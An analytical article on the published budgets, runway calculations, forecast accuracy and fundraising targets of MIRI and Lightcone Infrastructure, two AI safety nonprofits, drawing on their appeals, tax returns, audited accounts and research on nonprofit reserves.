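# Published budgets and runway in AI safety fundraisers: MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure

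## What do a published budget and runway tell a donor?

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Nonprofits that depend on donations do much of this work. When they ask for money, some publish fairly detailed figures on what they expect to spend, how much money they have, how long it would last and what more would pay for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did so in its fundraisers from 2016 to 2019 and again in 2025, and Lightcone Infrastructure has done so since 2023.

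MIRI was founded in 2000 and for most of its history did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. It now spends most of its effort warning policymakers and the public that the race to build such AI has to stop. Its chair, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lightcone runs LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, and Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley, California, that it rents out for conferences and other events.

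Small donors matter to both organizations partly because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant program funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, offered each of them a matching grant in 2025. These grants pay out only in proportion to what other people give. MIRI has another reason to seek new donors, since its largest gifts came some years ago and for different work. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, an entry in its nonprofit database, lists tax data showing contributions of $25.8M in 2021 and $0.6M in 2024. When MIRI (2025) launched its first fundraiser in six years, it wrote that it did not know how many past funders would also pay for communications and governance.

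A few terms recur in these appeals. A *budget* is what an organization expects to spend in a coming year, often a range with a point estimate. A *budget breakdown* divides that sum into categories such as staff, programs and operations, while a line-item budget goes down to single costs, such as one rent bill. *Reserves* are money on hand that can pay for future spending. *Runway* is how long the reserves would last if no new income arrived:

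runway in years = reserves ÷ yearly spending

A *funding target* is the amount a fundraiser aims to raise for a stated use. Some organizations set several, from a basic target to a stretch target.

### MIRI's 2025 target

MIRI tries to keep at least two years of reserves, which it says lets it hire, start long projects and spend less of its time fundraising. Its median projection for 2026 was $8M, so two years came to $16M. It expected to have $10M left on 31 December 2025 if nobody gave anything more. The target was the difference:

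(2 × $8M) − $10M = $6M

Donors were to supply $4.4M of this and the SFF match the other $1.6M.

The runway depends on which yearly spending figure is used to calculate it. At $8M a year, $10M in reserves lasts 15 months. MIRI also warned that spending could reach $10M or more if it grew quickly, and at $10M a year the same reserves last 12 months. At the $7.1M it expected to have spent in 2025, they would last 17 months.

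| Raised, including the match | Reserves | Runway at $8M a year | Runway at $10M a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10M | 15 months | 12 months |
| $6M (target) | $16M | 24 months | 19 months |
| $10M (stretch target) | $20M | 30 months | 24 months |

MIRI said the $10M stretch target would let it hire faster and run more experiments while keeping two years of runway. It did not show its calculation, but the figure matches the two-year rule at the higher budget, since two years at $10M, less the $10M in the bank, leaves $10M to raise. The first $6M therefore buys nine more months of the median plan, and the next $4M lets MIRI afford a larger plan with the same two years of runway.

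The $6M gap comes entirely from the two-year rule. MIRI would have needed $2M if it aimed for 18 months of reserves, and would have had $2M to spare if it aimed for one year. A donor who accepts the $8M budget can still disagree about the $6M, based on how much financial security they think a research and advocacy group should have.

The runway formula also leaves out fairly likely income. MIRI (2024) reported that it kept most of its reserves in stocks and bonds, and that their rise that year had helped keep it above two years of reserves. A market fall would shorten the runway.

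For the budget itself, MIRI gave this breakdown:

| Category | People | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | $1.3M | $1.2M | $2.6M |
| Outreach | $2.0M | $1.2M | $3.2M |
| Research | $2.1M | $0.2M | $2.3M |

Outreach covers the communications work, and Research covers most of the governance work. The category totals add up to $8.1M, but their parts add up to $8.0M because MIRI rounded each figure. About two thirds of the money, $5.4M, pays for people. That includes $0.6M to $1M for staff MIRI had not yet hired, so the "median" budget already includes some growth.

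All this is in a footnote, which MIRI called an oversimplified summary that leaves out many caveats. It lists categories but not individual costs. A donor can see that Outreach has $1.2M for programs, but not whether that means advertising, events or travel, and so can't judge whether the amount is reasonable.

### What charities must publish anyway

Most US charities must file Form 990, a yearly financial return, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whether or not they are raising money. Organizations with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can file a shorter version, and the smallest send only an electronic notice. A charity must let the public inspect each return for three years, though it may withhold its donors' names, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*.

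The return arrives months after the year it covers. The IRS's *Annual exempt organization return* sets the deadline at the 15th day of the fifth month after the accounting year ends, which is 15 May for a charity that uses calendar years, and a six-month extension is automatic on request. MIRI used most of that extension. Its chief financial officer signed MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, on 7 November 2025, about 22 months after the January 2024 spending it includes.

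The delay in tax returns can badly mislead a donor. MIRI reported expenses of $6.5M for 2024 and net assets of $15.2M at the end of that year, which gives a runway of 28 months. MIRI's own forecast for the end of 2025 gives 15 months. A donor who relied on the newest tax return during the fundraiser would have thought MIRI's runway was almost twice as long as it was.

Net assets are also only a rough measure of reserves. They are everything an organization owns minus everything it owes, so they can include buildings and equipment, which it can't use directly to pay salaries.

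Unlike the fundraiser post, Form 990 is signed by an officer under penalty of perjury and lists the pay of officers and the best-paid employees by name. ProPublica shows $599,970 for Yudkowsky in 2024, while the fundraiser gave only totals for "people costs".

But the form covers the past, with no line for next year's budget, how long the money should last or what another $100,000 would do. British rules come a little closer to requiring this information. According to *Charity reserves*, guidance on the UK government's website, a charity's annual report must state its reserves policy, which explains why the charity holds the amount it does. MIRI voluntarily made a statement of this kind when it gave its two-year goal and the reason for it.

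### The next dollar and the average dollar

A budget breakdown shows how the average dollar is spent. In MIRI's 2026 projection, about 32 cents of each dollar go to Operations, 40 to Outreach and 28 to Research. But someone deciding whether to give $1,000 needs to know what the gift would change. Economists call this the marginal effect, and it can be much larger or smaller than the average.

MIRI's $10M in the bank already covered its whole median budget for 2026, with $2M left over. On the simplest accounting, a gift made in December 2025 therefore pays for work in April 2027 or later, and later still if a large donor turns up in the meantime. The gift can affect 2026 only by changing what MIRI is willing to commit to. MIRI wrote that it was unsure whether it would hire one or two people for its communications team or many more, partly because it did not know how much money it would have.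 A gift might well change what MIRI does in 2026, but MIRI did not say in the fundraiser how its staff or projects would differ if it raised $4M rather than $3M.

There is some evidence that an extra dollar given to a nonprofit does less good than its average dollar. *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?* (Walsh, 2025) studied 567 US nonprofits that each received one large unrestricted gift from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott between 2020 and 2022. The gifts averaged $8.4M, close to a full year's revenue for the recipients. Walsh compared changes at each recipient with changes at four financially similar nonprofits that had not received such a gift. Recipients, some of which had never made grants before, began to pass more of their money on to other organizations and individuals. Grants rose by up to 2.5 percentage points as a share of their spending, from a base of 12%.

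Walsh infers decreasing returns to scale, reasoning that an organization starts giving money away once its own programs benefit less from it. The inference depends on a model in which grants stay equally useful however many the organization makes. It is also an average over hundreds of charities, and a small group trying to influence governments could be an exception if it needs to reach a certain size before anyone listens. That would be a reason to give MIRI more, but a donor would want MIRI to make the case, because a table of average costs doesn't show what an additional dollar would achieve.

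### Prudence or lack of need

If the fundraiser succeeds, MIRI will have two years of runway, which could deter some donors and attract others. Marudas (2015), in *Do donors implicitly ignore fixed assets when assessing nonprofit organizational wealth?*, explains the theory behind both responses. A wealthy charity will take longer to spend a new gift, so a donor who wants results soon should prefer a poorer one. But a wealthy charity is also less likely to collapse, so a donor who wants the work to continue may prefer it.

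The management case for holding reserves is fairly strong. In *Running on Empty*, Calabrese describes reserves as a way to keep programs going through financial shocks, and finds that the lack of them is widespread across the nonprofit sector, not just among small organizations. In *Proverbs of Nonprofit Financial Management*, Mitchell and Calabrese (2019) count "be lean" among the conventional rules that keep a charity looking trustworthy but often get in the way of its aims. But in *Do Operating Reserves Stabilize Spending by Nonprofit Organizations?*, Calabrese (2018) notes that theories of how managers behave when nobody owns the organization predict that some will use reserves for their own benefit.

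There is no agreed limit on how much a charity should hold in reserves. nfpSynergy's *Public prefer charities to keep low cash reserves* reports a survey of 1,000 people in which only 6% thought a charity should hold more than a year's spending. *The Effects of Accumulated Wealth and Corporate Governance Quality on Nonprofit Performance* (Hetrick, 2018) reports that charity monitors, including the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, regard anything under three years as reasonable. MIRI's $10M was already too much by the survey's standard before the fundraiser began, but its $16M goal would be well within the monitors' limit.

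Calabrese (2011), in *Do Donors Penalize Nonprofit Organizations with Accumulated Wealth?*, tested whether a nonprofit's accumulated wealth affects the contributions it later receives from individuals. The study found that later contributions fall when donors would see the wealth as excessive. Calabrese advises managers to build modest reserves.

Other results are more mixed. Marudas used tax data from 2000 and 2001 on 4,633 US nonprofits to estimate how wealth related to donations, controlling for size, age, fundraising and other factors. Marudas defined wealth as net assets divided by yearly expenses other than fundraising. Among education charities, 10% more wealth went with roughly 3% more donations. The relation was also positive in health and human services, but among philanthropic organizations 10% more wealth went with about 1% less in donations, and in the arts there was no clear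 relation. These are correlations, and donations may partly cause the wealth, since charities that donors like tend to become rich. Marudas raises this problem for the education group.

The Scott gifts come closer to an experiment, because the recipients did not expect them. Walsh found that over the following two years recipients drew additional contributions worth 64% of the average gift, compared with the similar nonprofits, so the sudden wealth evidently did not deter donors. But a gift from Scott is also a public endorsement, and recipients did not hold the money for long. They increased their spending by more than the value of the gift within the two years. Donors may respond differently to a charity that announces it will hold two years of spending in reserve.

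None of these studies covers AI safety donors, who may well read a fundraiser more closely than the average giver. MIRI has treated a long runway as a reason to ask for less. In 2024 it dropped plans for a formal fundraiser after finding that its projected $16M would last just over two years. It published a short update instead, telling readers that it did not urgently need funds but still welcomed donations as a sign of whether people would support its new strategy.

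## How well did MIRI's published forecasts match what it later spent?

MIRI spent about 25% more than it forecast in both 2018 and 2019. Runway estimates depend on forecast spending, so an overrun of that size would make 18 months of reserves last only about 14 months.

The table below lists MIRI's forecasts and its later spending. The Form 990 figures come from ProPublica. I calculated the error from MIRI's point estimate, or the middle of its range where it gave no point estimate, and its own figure for actual spending. For 2024, I took actual spending from the Form 990.

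| Year | Forecast | Actual, by MIRI's figures | Form 990 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.83M | $1.73M | $1.76M | −5% |
| 2017 | $2M to $2.2M | $2.1M | $2.12M | 0% |
| 2018 | $2.8M | $3.5M | $3.66M | +25% |
| 2019 | $4.8M ($4.4M to $5.5M) | $6M | $6.05M | +25% |
| 2020 | $6.8M ($6.4M to $7.4M) | $7.7M | $7.72M | +13% |
| 2024 | $5.6M | – | $6.51M | +16% |
| 2025 | $6.5M to $7M | $7.1M | – | +5% |

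MIRI spent slightly less than planned in 2016, was on target in 2017, and overspent in every later year listed. Four of the forecasts were ranges, and only the 2017 range contained the actual spending, though 2025 spending was only $0.1M above its range. MIRI's figures for past spending are within 5% of those in its tax returns.

MIRI's accurate forecast for 2017 involved some luck. In September 2016, MIRI (2016) predicted that it would spend $2M to $2.2M. It raised its point estimate to $2.25M the next April, and MIRI (2017) then cut it to $1.9M in December. MIRI spent just under $2.1M, according to its *2017 in review* (2018), so the earliest forecast was the most accurate of the three. The December estimate was about 10% too low, with only a month of the year left. MIRI's $7.1M figure for 2025 is also an estimate from the start of December.

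### Hiring and windfalls

MIRI has repeatedly named the pace of hiring as its largest source of uncertainty. Its early forecasts were off because it took on fewer new researchers than expected in 2016 and several left for other projects in 2017.

MIRI's spending exceeded its forecasts for 2018 and 2019, but not because it hired more people than planned. In December 2017 MIRI planned to add about ten research staff over two years, and expected this to bring spending to $2.8M in 2018 and $3.5M in 2019. A year later, MIRI (2018) reported that it had added only two but would spend about $3.5M that year. By December 2019 it had added eight, with a ninth due in February, and MIRI (2019) put the year's spending at around $6M, about 71% above the original forecast.

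MIRI spent more than it forecast in 2018 mainly because it had far more money than it expected, after its 2017 fundraiser brought in twice the highest target. It ran eight all-expenses-paid workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, which led to one hire and about ten promising candidates. It also offered higher salaries to senior recruits, gave raises to staff who had accepted low pay, ran a larger internship program and worried less about price when looking for offices.

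MIRI considered this money very well spent. A skeptical donor could conclude from the same list that MIRI's spending grew to fit the money available. The workshops are fairly easy to defend because they produced candidates, but an outsider can't easily judge whether a more expensive office was worth it.

MIRI acknowledged in a footnote that it would probably spend more if it raised more, but its model for 2019 did not account for this. MIRI also acknowledged there that the model treated costs as independent. Some costs rise together, since more staff need more office space, and a model that ignores this will give too narrow a range.

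The 2019 forecast also left out one-time costs, such as moving to new offices, which MIRI expected to be large. MIRI didn't report how much of the $6M went to such costs, so the error on the costs it did forecast may be well below 25%. MIRI didn't blame these costs for the difference, and wrote that spending had fallen outside the published range but was in line with the higher end of estimates it had revised internally early that year.

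MIRI reported its own misses for 2016 to 2019, mostly in footnotes to the next fundraiser post, but it has been less forthcoming since. In its 2024 update, MIRI gave its 2020 spending as $7.7M without mentioning that it had forecast $6.8M. In the 2025 fundraiser, it likewise didn't compare its $7.1M in spending with the $6.5M to $7M it had forecast a year earlier.

### The 2024 gap

Late in 2024, MIRI projected that it would spend $5.6M that year. The return it later filed shows $6.5M. MIRI's audited *Financial Statements* (2025) show a total that differs from the return's only by about $28,000 in investment fees.

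Much of the gap is probably AI Impacts, an independent research group housed at MIRI. It has its own earmarked donations, which MIRI excluded from its fundraising figures in 2018. The accounts don't state what AI Impacts spent, but they allow an estimate. Its fund held $416,870 at the start of 2024 and $166,395 at the end. If all of the year's $310,550 in new restricted income was for AI Impacts, it spent:

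$416,870 + $310,550 − $166,395 = $561,025

Without that sum, MIRI's audited spending was about $5.9M, or 6% above the projection. The accounts contain no explanation for the remaining $0.3M. MIRI also spent $340,000 on fixed assets, mostly improvements to a leased office, but little of that is in the 2024 total because accounting rules spread the cost over several years.

MIRI's forecast of its reserves was also too high. It had projected $16M for the end of 2024, but its accounts show $15.0M in financial assets. That was still enough for almost exactly two years at the spending MIRI later projected for 2025 and 2026.

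Donors had restricted $6.3M of these assets, nearly all of it until later dates, which left $8.7M for general spending within a year. MIRI's 2024 update didn't mention the restrictions. They made little difference to MIRI, because $8.7M was more than enough for 2025, but similar restrictions could matter a lot to a charity with less to spare.

The audit also gives some of the detail missing from MIRI's fundraiser budgets. In 2024, MIRI spent $1.8M on Outreach, all but about $160,000 of it on employees' pay, benefits and payroll taxes. MIRI projected $1.2M for Outreach programs in 2026, more than seven times that $160,000, though some growth is unsurprising because the book campaign came in between.

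### How MIRI set its targets

MIRI's spending forecasts feed into its fundraising targets, but the rule connecting them has changed with every fundraiser. The totals below include matching funds.

| Fundraiser | Rule | Targets | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Keep one year of runway | $750k, $1M, $1.25M | $589k |
| 2017 | Keep 1.5 years of runway | $625k, $850k, $1.25M | $2.5M |
| 2018 | Raise enough this year to pay for next year | $500k, $1.2M | $952k |
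| 2019 | Hold 1.25 to 1.5 years of reserves | $1M | $601k |
| 2025 | Hold two years of reserves | $6M, $10M | $3.4M |

Before its 2016 fundraiser, MIRI had about 14 months of runway. Reaching the basic target would let it grow as planned, with some caution. With $1M it would take more risks, even though hiring quickly might leave it with less than a year of runway. Raising $1.25M would remove most of that danger. MIRI said donations beyond that would probably not change its 2017 plans much.

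MIRI moved to 1.5 years of runway in 2017 because it had grown. Meeting the first fundraising target would pay for its hiring plans in 2018 but not 2019, and meeting the second would cover both years. The third would let it hire about twice as fast or pay new researchers more. MIRI set these targets by assuming that the fundraiser would bring in a third of its donations up to the start of 2019, excluding a large expected grant. It also left out surprise gifts, which it thought unwise to count on.

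Most of the money then came from unexpected gifts. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports that two thirds of the $2.5M came in cryptocurrency, including about $764,000 from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

The 2018 targets came from simple subtraction. MIRI had raised about $4.3M by late November and expected to spend $4.8M in 2019, or $5.5M at the top of its range:

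$4.8M − $4.3M = $500k

$5.5M − $4.3M = $1.2M

The first target of MIRI's 2018 fundraiser was meant to cover its expected spending, and the second was meant to cover faster growth. The fundraiser raised $951,817, about 37% of it from matching, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019).

The rule for setting a fundraising target can affect it more than the forecast does. MIRI already had about 1.5 years of reserves in late 2018, so a target of simply holding 1.5 years would have required raising almost nothing. MIRI wrote that other methods gave similar targets to the ones it chose, but it didn't show those calculations. In 2019, the change of rule lowered the target instead. MIRI's tax return shows $4.5M in contributions that year, including the fundraiser, so raising enough to pay for a $6.8M budget would have meant a target of nearly $3M instead of $1M. The changes make it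 hard to compare targets across years, but they don't look like a consistent attempt to inflate them.

Missing a fundraising target may also matter less than it sounds. MIRI raised 60% of its 2019 goal, but the $400,000 shortfall equalled about three weeks of its 2020 budget. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) put MIRI's reserves at 1.2 to 1.4 years, just below its goal for reserves, and said it could still pursue most of its growth plans. MIRI's list of possible reasons for the shortfall included low cryptocurrency prices, its policy of not publishing most research, fewer matching offers and donors' doubts about whether a larger MIRI still needed their money.

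### The 2016 shortfall

MIRI's 2016 fundraiser raised $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of the basic target. MIRI had replaced its usual summer and winter drives with a single one in September and October. MIRI's best guess in its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) was that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year to give. If support had actually declined, MIRI would need a bigger runway before hiring many more people.

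MIRI said closing the gap would let it try out promising researchers it couldn't otherwise afford to. An extra $75,000 a year would probably pay for one more three-month trial over the next 18 months, up to a maximum of three to five trials. This is much closer to what a donor needs to know than the average costs in MIRI's 2025 budget.

Donors closed the gap by 22 December. MIRI had counted $1.73M in revenue by 11 November, including a $500,000 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker. Its tax return shows $2.36M for the full year, so roughly $600,000 arrived in the last seven weeks, which fits MIRI's guess that donors were waiting to give.

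### Small targets and honest targets

MIRI could have made its fundraisers look more successful by setting an easy first target. MIRI's Rob Bensinger considered the case for this in a comment on the discussion site Arbital (Bensinger 2016). He felt less inclined to give to a fundraiser that seemed to be failing, and felt that moving one from 90% to 92% of its target achieved more than moving it from 10% to 12%, though he recognized that the opposite could be true. A small early milestone might therefore encourage people to give sooner.

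But Bensinger worried that a "toy" first target would make targets meaningless, encourage complacency and suggest that MIRI needed little money. He wrote that MIRI had no small target in 2016 partly because reaching it wouldn't have been good enough.

The issue came up again in 2018, when the bottom of MIRI's forecast for 2019 was $4.4M, only $100,000 more than it had already raised. MIRI considered making $100,000 its first target but decided that such a small figure would be misleading beside a budget of $4.4M to $5.5M, and explained this in a footnote. Its spending in 2019 supported that decision. MIRI spent around $6M, so even the $1.2M target was about $500,000 too low to cover the year.

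In 2017 MIRI also wrote that its longer runway might make this "a better year than usual" for long-time supporters to fund other projects, though it didn't know of any better use for additional money. This suggests that MIRI wasn't only trying to maximize donations.

### Five years without a fundraiser

In 2019 MIRI expected to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021, with spending rising in proportion. Spending instead fell from $7.7M in 2020 to $6.8M in 2021 and $5.3M in 2022, as MIRI scaled back its technical research. This was the second time MIRI's two-year forecast was badly wrong. The earlier one was too low, and this one was too high. These errors are a reason for caution about a two-year runway, which depends on second-year spending.

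MIRI ran no fundraisers from 2020 to 2024 because large gifts in 2020 and 2021 had made them unnecessary. Its net assets rose from $8.6M at the end of 2019 to $29.6M at the end of 2021, then fell to $15.2M by the end of 2024 as it funded its spending mainly from savings.

When it returned to fundraising, MIRI (2025) raised just over $1.8M from donors and secured the full $1.6M SFF match. The total of $3.4M was 57% of the $6M target. About 350 people gave, more than half of them for the first time, and over 70% of the donors' money arrived on or after 25 December.

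MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) calls the 2025 fundraiser its largest ever, which is true only if the match is included. Excluding matching funds, donors gave $1.8M in 2025 and about $2.2M in 2017, when a group of poker players provided a $300,000 match.

The shortfall was soon covered. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9M to complete the goal, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10M shortly afterwards. These gifts, the rest of the fundraiser and the $10M MIRI had expected to have left come to about $26M, or more than three years of spending at $8M a year. MIRI wrote that it could now be much more confident about hiring and ambitious plans. If it responds as it did to the windfall of 2017, it will spend well over $8M a year and the money won't last as long.

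## Do Lightcone's budgets and shutdown warnings inform donors or press them?

MIRI began its 2025 fundraiser with 15 months of runway. Lightcone began its fundraiser that December with less than a month of runway, and warned that it would probably close if it raised under $1.4M. Two of its three largest funders had stopped giving. One, a grant fund, disappeared when its parent, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed in 2022. The other, Open Philanthropy, stopped because its main funder no longer accepted recommendations to support Lightcone. That left the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and several hundred individual donors.

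Lightcone Infrastructure published its 2025 accounts in the December appeal, *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, written by Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization. In round figures they come to this:

| | Cost | Program revenue | Left for donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthaven | $3.6M | $3.2M | $0.4M |
| LessWrong and other projects (net) | $1.7M | – | $1.7M |
| Deferred mortgage interest | $1.0M | – | $1.0M |
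| Total | $6.3M | $3.2M | $3.1M |

Lighthaven's $3.6M includes $1M of mortgage interest for 2025. The other $1M was interest deferred from the year before. Without that deferred interest, the same work would have needed $2.1M from donors. Lightcone expected Lighthaven to earn $100,000 to $200,000 more in 2026, which brings the figure down to the $2M Lightcone said it needed for the coming year.

Habryka writes in the main text that Lightcone paid its 2024 interest late, in 2025, but in a footnote he writes that it deferred the payment from 2023 to 2024. The main text is right. According to Lightcone's late-2024 appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, the payment was due in early November 2024 and the lender agreed to wait until March 2025.

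Two other footnotes matter more to a donor. Lighthaven's costs included about $300,000 of property tax, and Lightcone has applied for an exemption that would refund it. But MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, was moving its summer program elsewhere. MATS had paid about $1.2M in 2025, more than a third of Lighthaven's revenue. Habryka thought other clients would eventually pay better, but the $2M figure depends on replacing the lost bookings fairly quickly.

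### Lighthaven's forecasts

Donors can now check forecasts that Lightcone published for Lighthaven. The 2025 upkeep figure below is the $3.6M total minus the year's interest.

| | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep | $0.8M | $1.6M | $1.6M | $2.6M |
| Interest | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Revenue | $1.0M | $1.8M | $2.6M | $3.2M |
| Shortfall | $0.8M | $0.8M | $0 | $0.4M |

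Lightcone's upkeep costs were double the forecast in 2024 and about 60% over it in 2025, much worse than MIRI's 25% overruns. But revenue also beat the forecast in both years, so the errors largely cancelled out. This is roughly what one would expect of a venue, since more events bring in more money and cost more to host. Lightcone had expected upkeep to stay flat in 2025 even as revenue grew, because it saw waste to cut and considered some costs one-time. It may also have categorized some costs differently in the two years.

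Lightcone accurately forecast how much it would need from donors in 2025. It asked for about $3M and needed $3.1M. Lighthaven fell $0.4M short of breaking even, but the other projects cost $1.7M instead of the roughly $2M the forecast implied.

### What readers learned by asking

Lightcone's more detailed budgets first appeared in comments. In 2023 a reader asked for financial statements, redacted if necessary, and Habryka replied with two tables. The first showed the past year's $10.5M in spending, including $6.25M to renovate the campus. The second was a $3M budget for the next year, with $1.6M for nine staff and $1M for interest. The reader had also asked what Lightcone would do with twice the money and how large a shortfall would force it to shut down. Habryka answered only the question about twice the money, but the reader still promised $1,000.

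In 2024, a prospective donor asked what made up Lighthaven's $1.6M of upkeep and what LessWrong cost to run. Habryka replied with something close to a line-item budget, detailed enough to list porters and cleaners. One donor who had feared a "bottomless money-pit" found the costs very reasonable after seeing the breakdown and gave $1,000.

Critics could also use the table to question specific costs. It listed $1.4M for six core staff, or about $230,000 each, and a pseudonymous reader asked whether Lightcone had considered halving salaries. Habryka replied that pay had already averaged half its normal level for six to eight months, and that he had given up his own salary and donated about $300,000. The $230,000 also covered payroll tax, insurance, office space and food, so average salaries were about 20% lower. Lightcone's normal policy is to pay about 70% of what a person could confidently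 expect to earn in industry, so half pay is about a third of an industry salary. Habryka expected to lose staff if it continued.

An average salary of about $185,000 is evidently the normal level, not the halved one, so the $3M Lightcone was asking for included restoring salaries. That's a reasonable thing to ask donors to fund, but it means the request was somewhat more than Lightcone needed to survive.

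Another donor gave $500 and said they hadn't given more because most of the money seemed to be going to Lighthaven, and the venue's debts might bring down LessWrong. Habryka disagreed, saying that Lighthaven was close to paying for itself apart from the deferred interest, and that most of the remaining cost came from LessWrong and the staff's other work. The donor then doubled the gift.

A colleague of Habryka's gave a more cautious answer in Lightcone Infrastructure's comments. He put Lighthaven's share of the year's donations at just under half, counting the late interest and 35% of core staff costs, and agreed that a bad year for the venue could endanger everything else. The 2025 accounts support his estimate, since Lighthaven's $0.4M gap and the $1M of late interest took about 45% of donations. The true share is higher if the venue costs in those accounts leave out core staff time.

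Donors who like only one of the projects can't easily fund just that one. When a reader raised the problem in 2025, Habryka compared it to wanting shares in Google DeepMind and having to buy Google. Earmarking wouldn't help much. If donors earmark $500,000 for LessWrong, and Lightcone already plans to spend more than that on it, Lightcone can move its other money elsewhere.

### What LessWrong costs

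In late 2025, Mikhail Samin, a former donor, publicly recommended against giving to Lightcone Infrastructure, which reprinted the summary of his case in its own appeal. Most of his case concerned Habryka's conduct and the clients Lighthaven would accept, but he also argued that supporting LessWrong costs much less than Lightcone spends. He doubted that a moderated website needs many hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, especially if volunteers and engineers in cheaper countries help build it, though he didn't hold this view strongly.

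Habryka's replies to Samin under the appeal were about who may rent the venue. He addressed the cost argument when another reader made a stronger version of it, claiming that a frugal team could run LessWrong for a tenth or even a hundredth of $1.4M. He said that LessWrong is complex software with no off-the-shelf substitute, and that most online forums are in decline.

The 2024 figures contradict the stronger claim. Servers alone cost about $120,000, or about 8.6% of $1.4M, though Habryka said some engineering work could lower that bill.

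Samin's milder claim is harder to settle. About four people's work on LessWrong cost roughly $800,000, and a smaller team would save money here. Habryka expects that the site would die within three or four years if development slowed greatly. He points to a single case, the original LessWrong, which had moderators and working servers but did not adapt to phones and lost its users. A donor who gave $100,000 in 2024 and nothing in 2025 wanted one or two people to run the site, mostly in maintenance mode.

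Some of the spending is plainly optional. In 2025 Lightcone spent about eight months of staff time rewriting the site's underlying code, and its staff disagreed about whether to do it. Moderation is harder to cut, because new content more than tripled that year and much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text.

### The shutdown threshold

By December 2025, Lightcone was answering the question that Habryka had passed over in 2023. It told donors what to expect at each level of funding:

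| Raised | What Lightcone expected to do |
|---|---|
| Under $1.4M | Close, sell Lighthaven and find a home for LessWrong's content |
| $1.4M | Survive by mortgaging a property it owns next to Lighthaven |
| $2M | Carry on as before, with at least one more major project and one or two hires |
| $3M | Build up some runway and pay for trial hires, contractors and new projects |

This is better information about what an extra dollar would do than MIRI gave in 2025. Lightcone estimated that the new mortgage would cost $70,000 a year in interest and another $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income from the property. A donor can see that getting from $1.4M to $2M would save Lightcone $100,000 to $120,000 a year and pay for the extra project and staff. The $2M level includes some growth, so it is a little more than business as usual.

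If the threshold is accurate, it is the most important fact in the budget for donors. A gift that keeps an organization open may be worth far more than the same gift a year later, and donors need the warning before the organization closes. If Habryka had hidden the problem to make Lightcone look stable, it would have been unfair to donors and to the groups booking Lighthaven for the following summer.

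But a threat of closure also presses people who haven't decided that Lightcone is the best use of their money. One donor described choosing how much to give in 2024 by imagining that Lighthaven had shut and how much they would regret having given nothing. This raised the figure to between $300 and $500, and the donor ended up giving $1,000. Habryka also argued that people who had benefited from Lightcone's work should help pay for it, and offered T-shirts, plaques and named rooms to those who did. The donor who stopped at $100,000 had felt drawn to give "on behalf of the community" but wrote that they usually regretted acting on that feeling.

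In 2025, one reader who had taken a pay cut and had a large medical bill still felt obliged to donate, and wrote that giving less than $1,000 would be free riding. Habryka didn't press this reader for more, but advised giving a symbolic amount and building up savings first.

Habryka also left the $1.4M survival threshold off the fundraiser's progress bar, which had marks at $1M and $2M. A reader found this strange, since $1M had no significance in the plan. Habryka replied that donors would focus too much on a mark at $1.4M, and that Lightcone would still face major cuts at that level. An organization trying to cause as much alarm as possible would surely have marked the point below which it would close. But the marks confused two readers, who took $1M for the survival level and so would have thought Lightcone was safe while it was still $400,000 short.

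### Testing the warning

Shutdown warnings are hard to check because, if the money comes in, nobody learns whether Lightcone would have closed without it. The person issuing the warning also has a lot of influence over whether it comes true. Habryka allowed for an exception, writing that Lightcone might continue below $1.4M if it had firm promises of more money.

The previous year's fundraiser is a partial test of these warnings. In late 2024 Habryka wrote that Lightcone had to raise $3M "to survive the next 12 months". The fundraiser brought in just over $2M, and Lightcone survived. SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, another grant program, gave more in the middle of 2025, which let Lightcone pay the late interest. If they hadn't, Lightcone planned to borrow against the neighboring property, worth about $1M, at what Habryka considered bad rates.

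The warning was right about how much Lightcone needed but wrong about what would happen if the fundraiser missed its target. Careful readers could have expected this, because Lightcone told them that some money would come from outside the fundraiser, mentioned the neighboring property in a footnote, and explained that the second million would last until the interest payment in November 2025. A donor who read only the summary would have thought the danger was more immediate than it was.

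The $1.4M threshold leaves less slack than the 2024 target did, because it already assumes that Lightcone takes out the loan. Lightcone may also be able to make its mortgage payments late. Lighthaven's mortgage lender is Jaan Tallinn, who is also SFF's main funder. Habryka put the mortgage at about $20M and thought that most buyers would turn the campus back into an ordinary hotel, worth perhaps $15M. A forced sale could therefore cost Tallinn several million dollars, which gives him a reason to be patient.

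In June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's Every.org donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155 raised toward $2M, about $57,000 above the shutdown threshold. The page may leave out large gifts that donors sent directly. If the total doesn't include SFF's match, the match would add about $182,000 and bring it to $1.64M, still well short of the amount needed for business as usual.

### What the matching grants add

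SFF offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6M donated to Lightcone. The full match of $325,000 would bring the total to about $2.9M, close to Lightcone's $3M goal.

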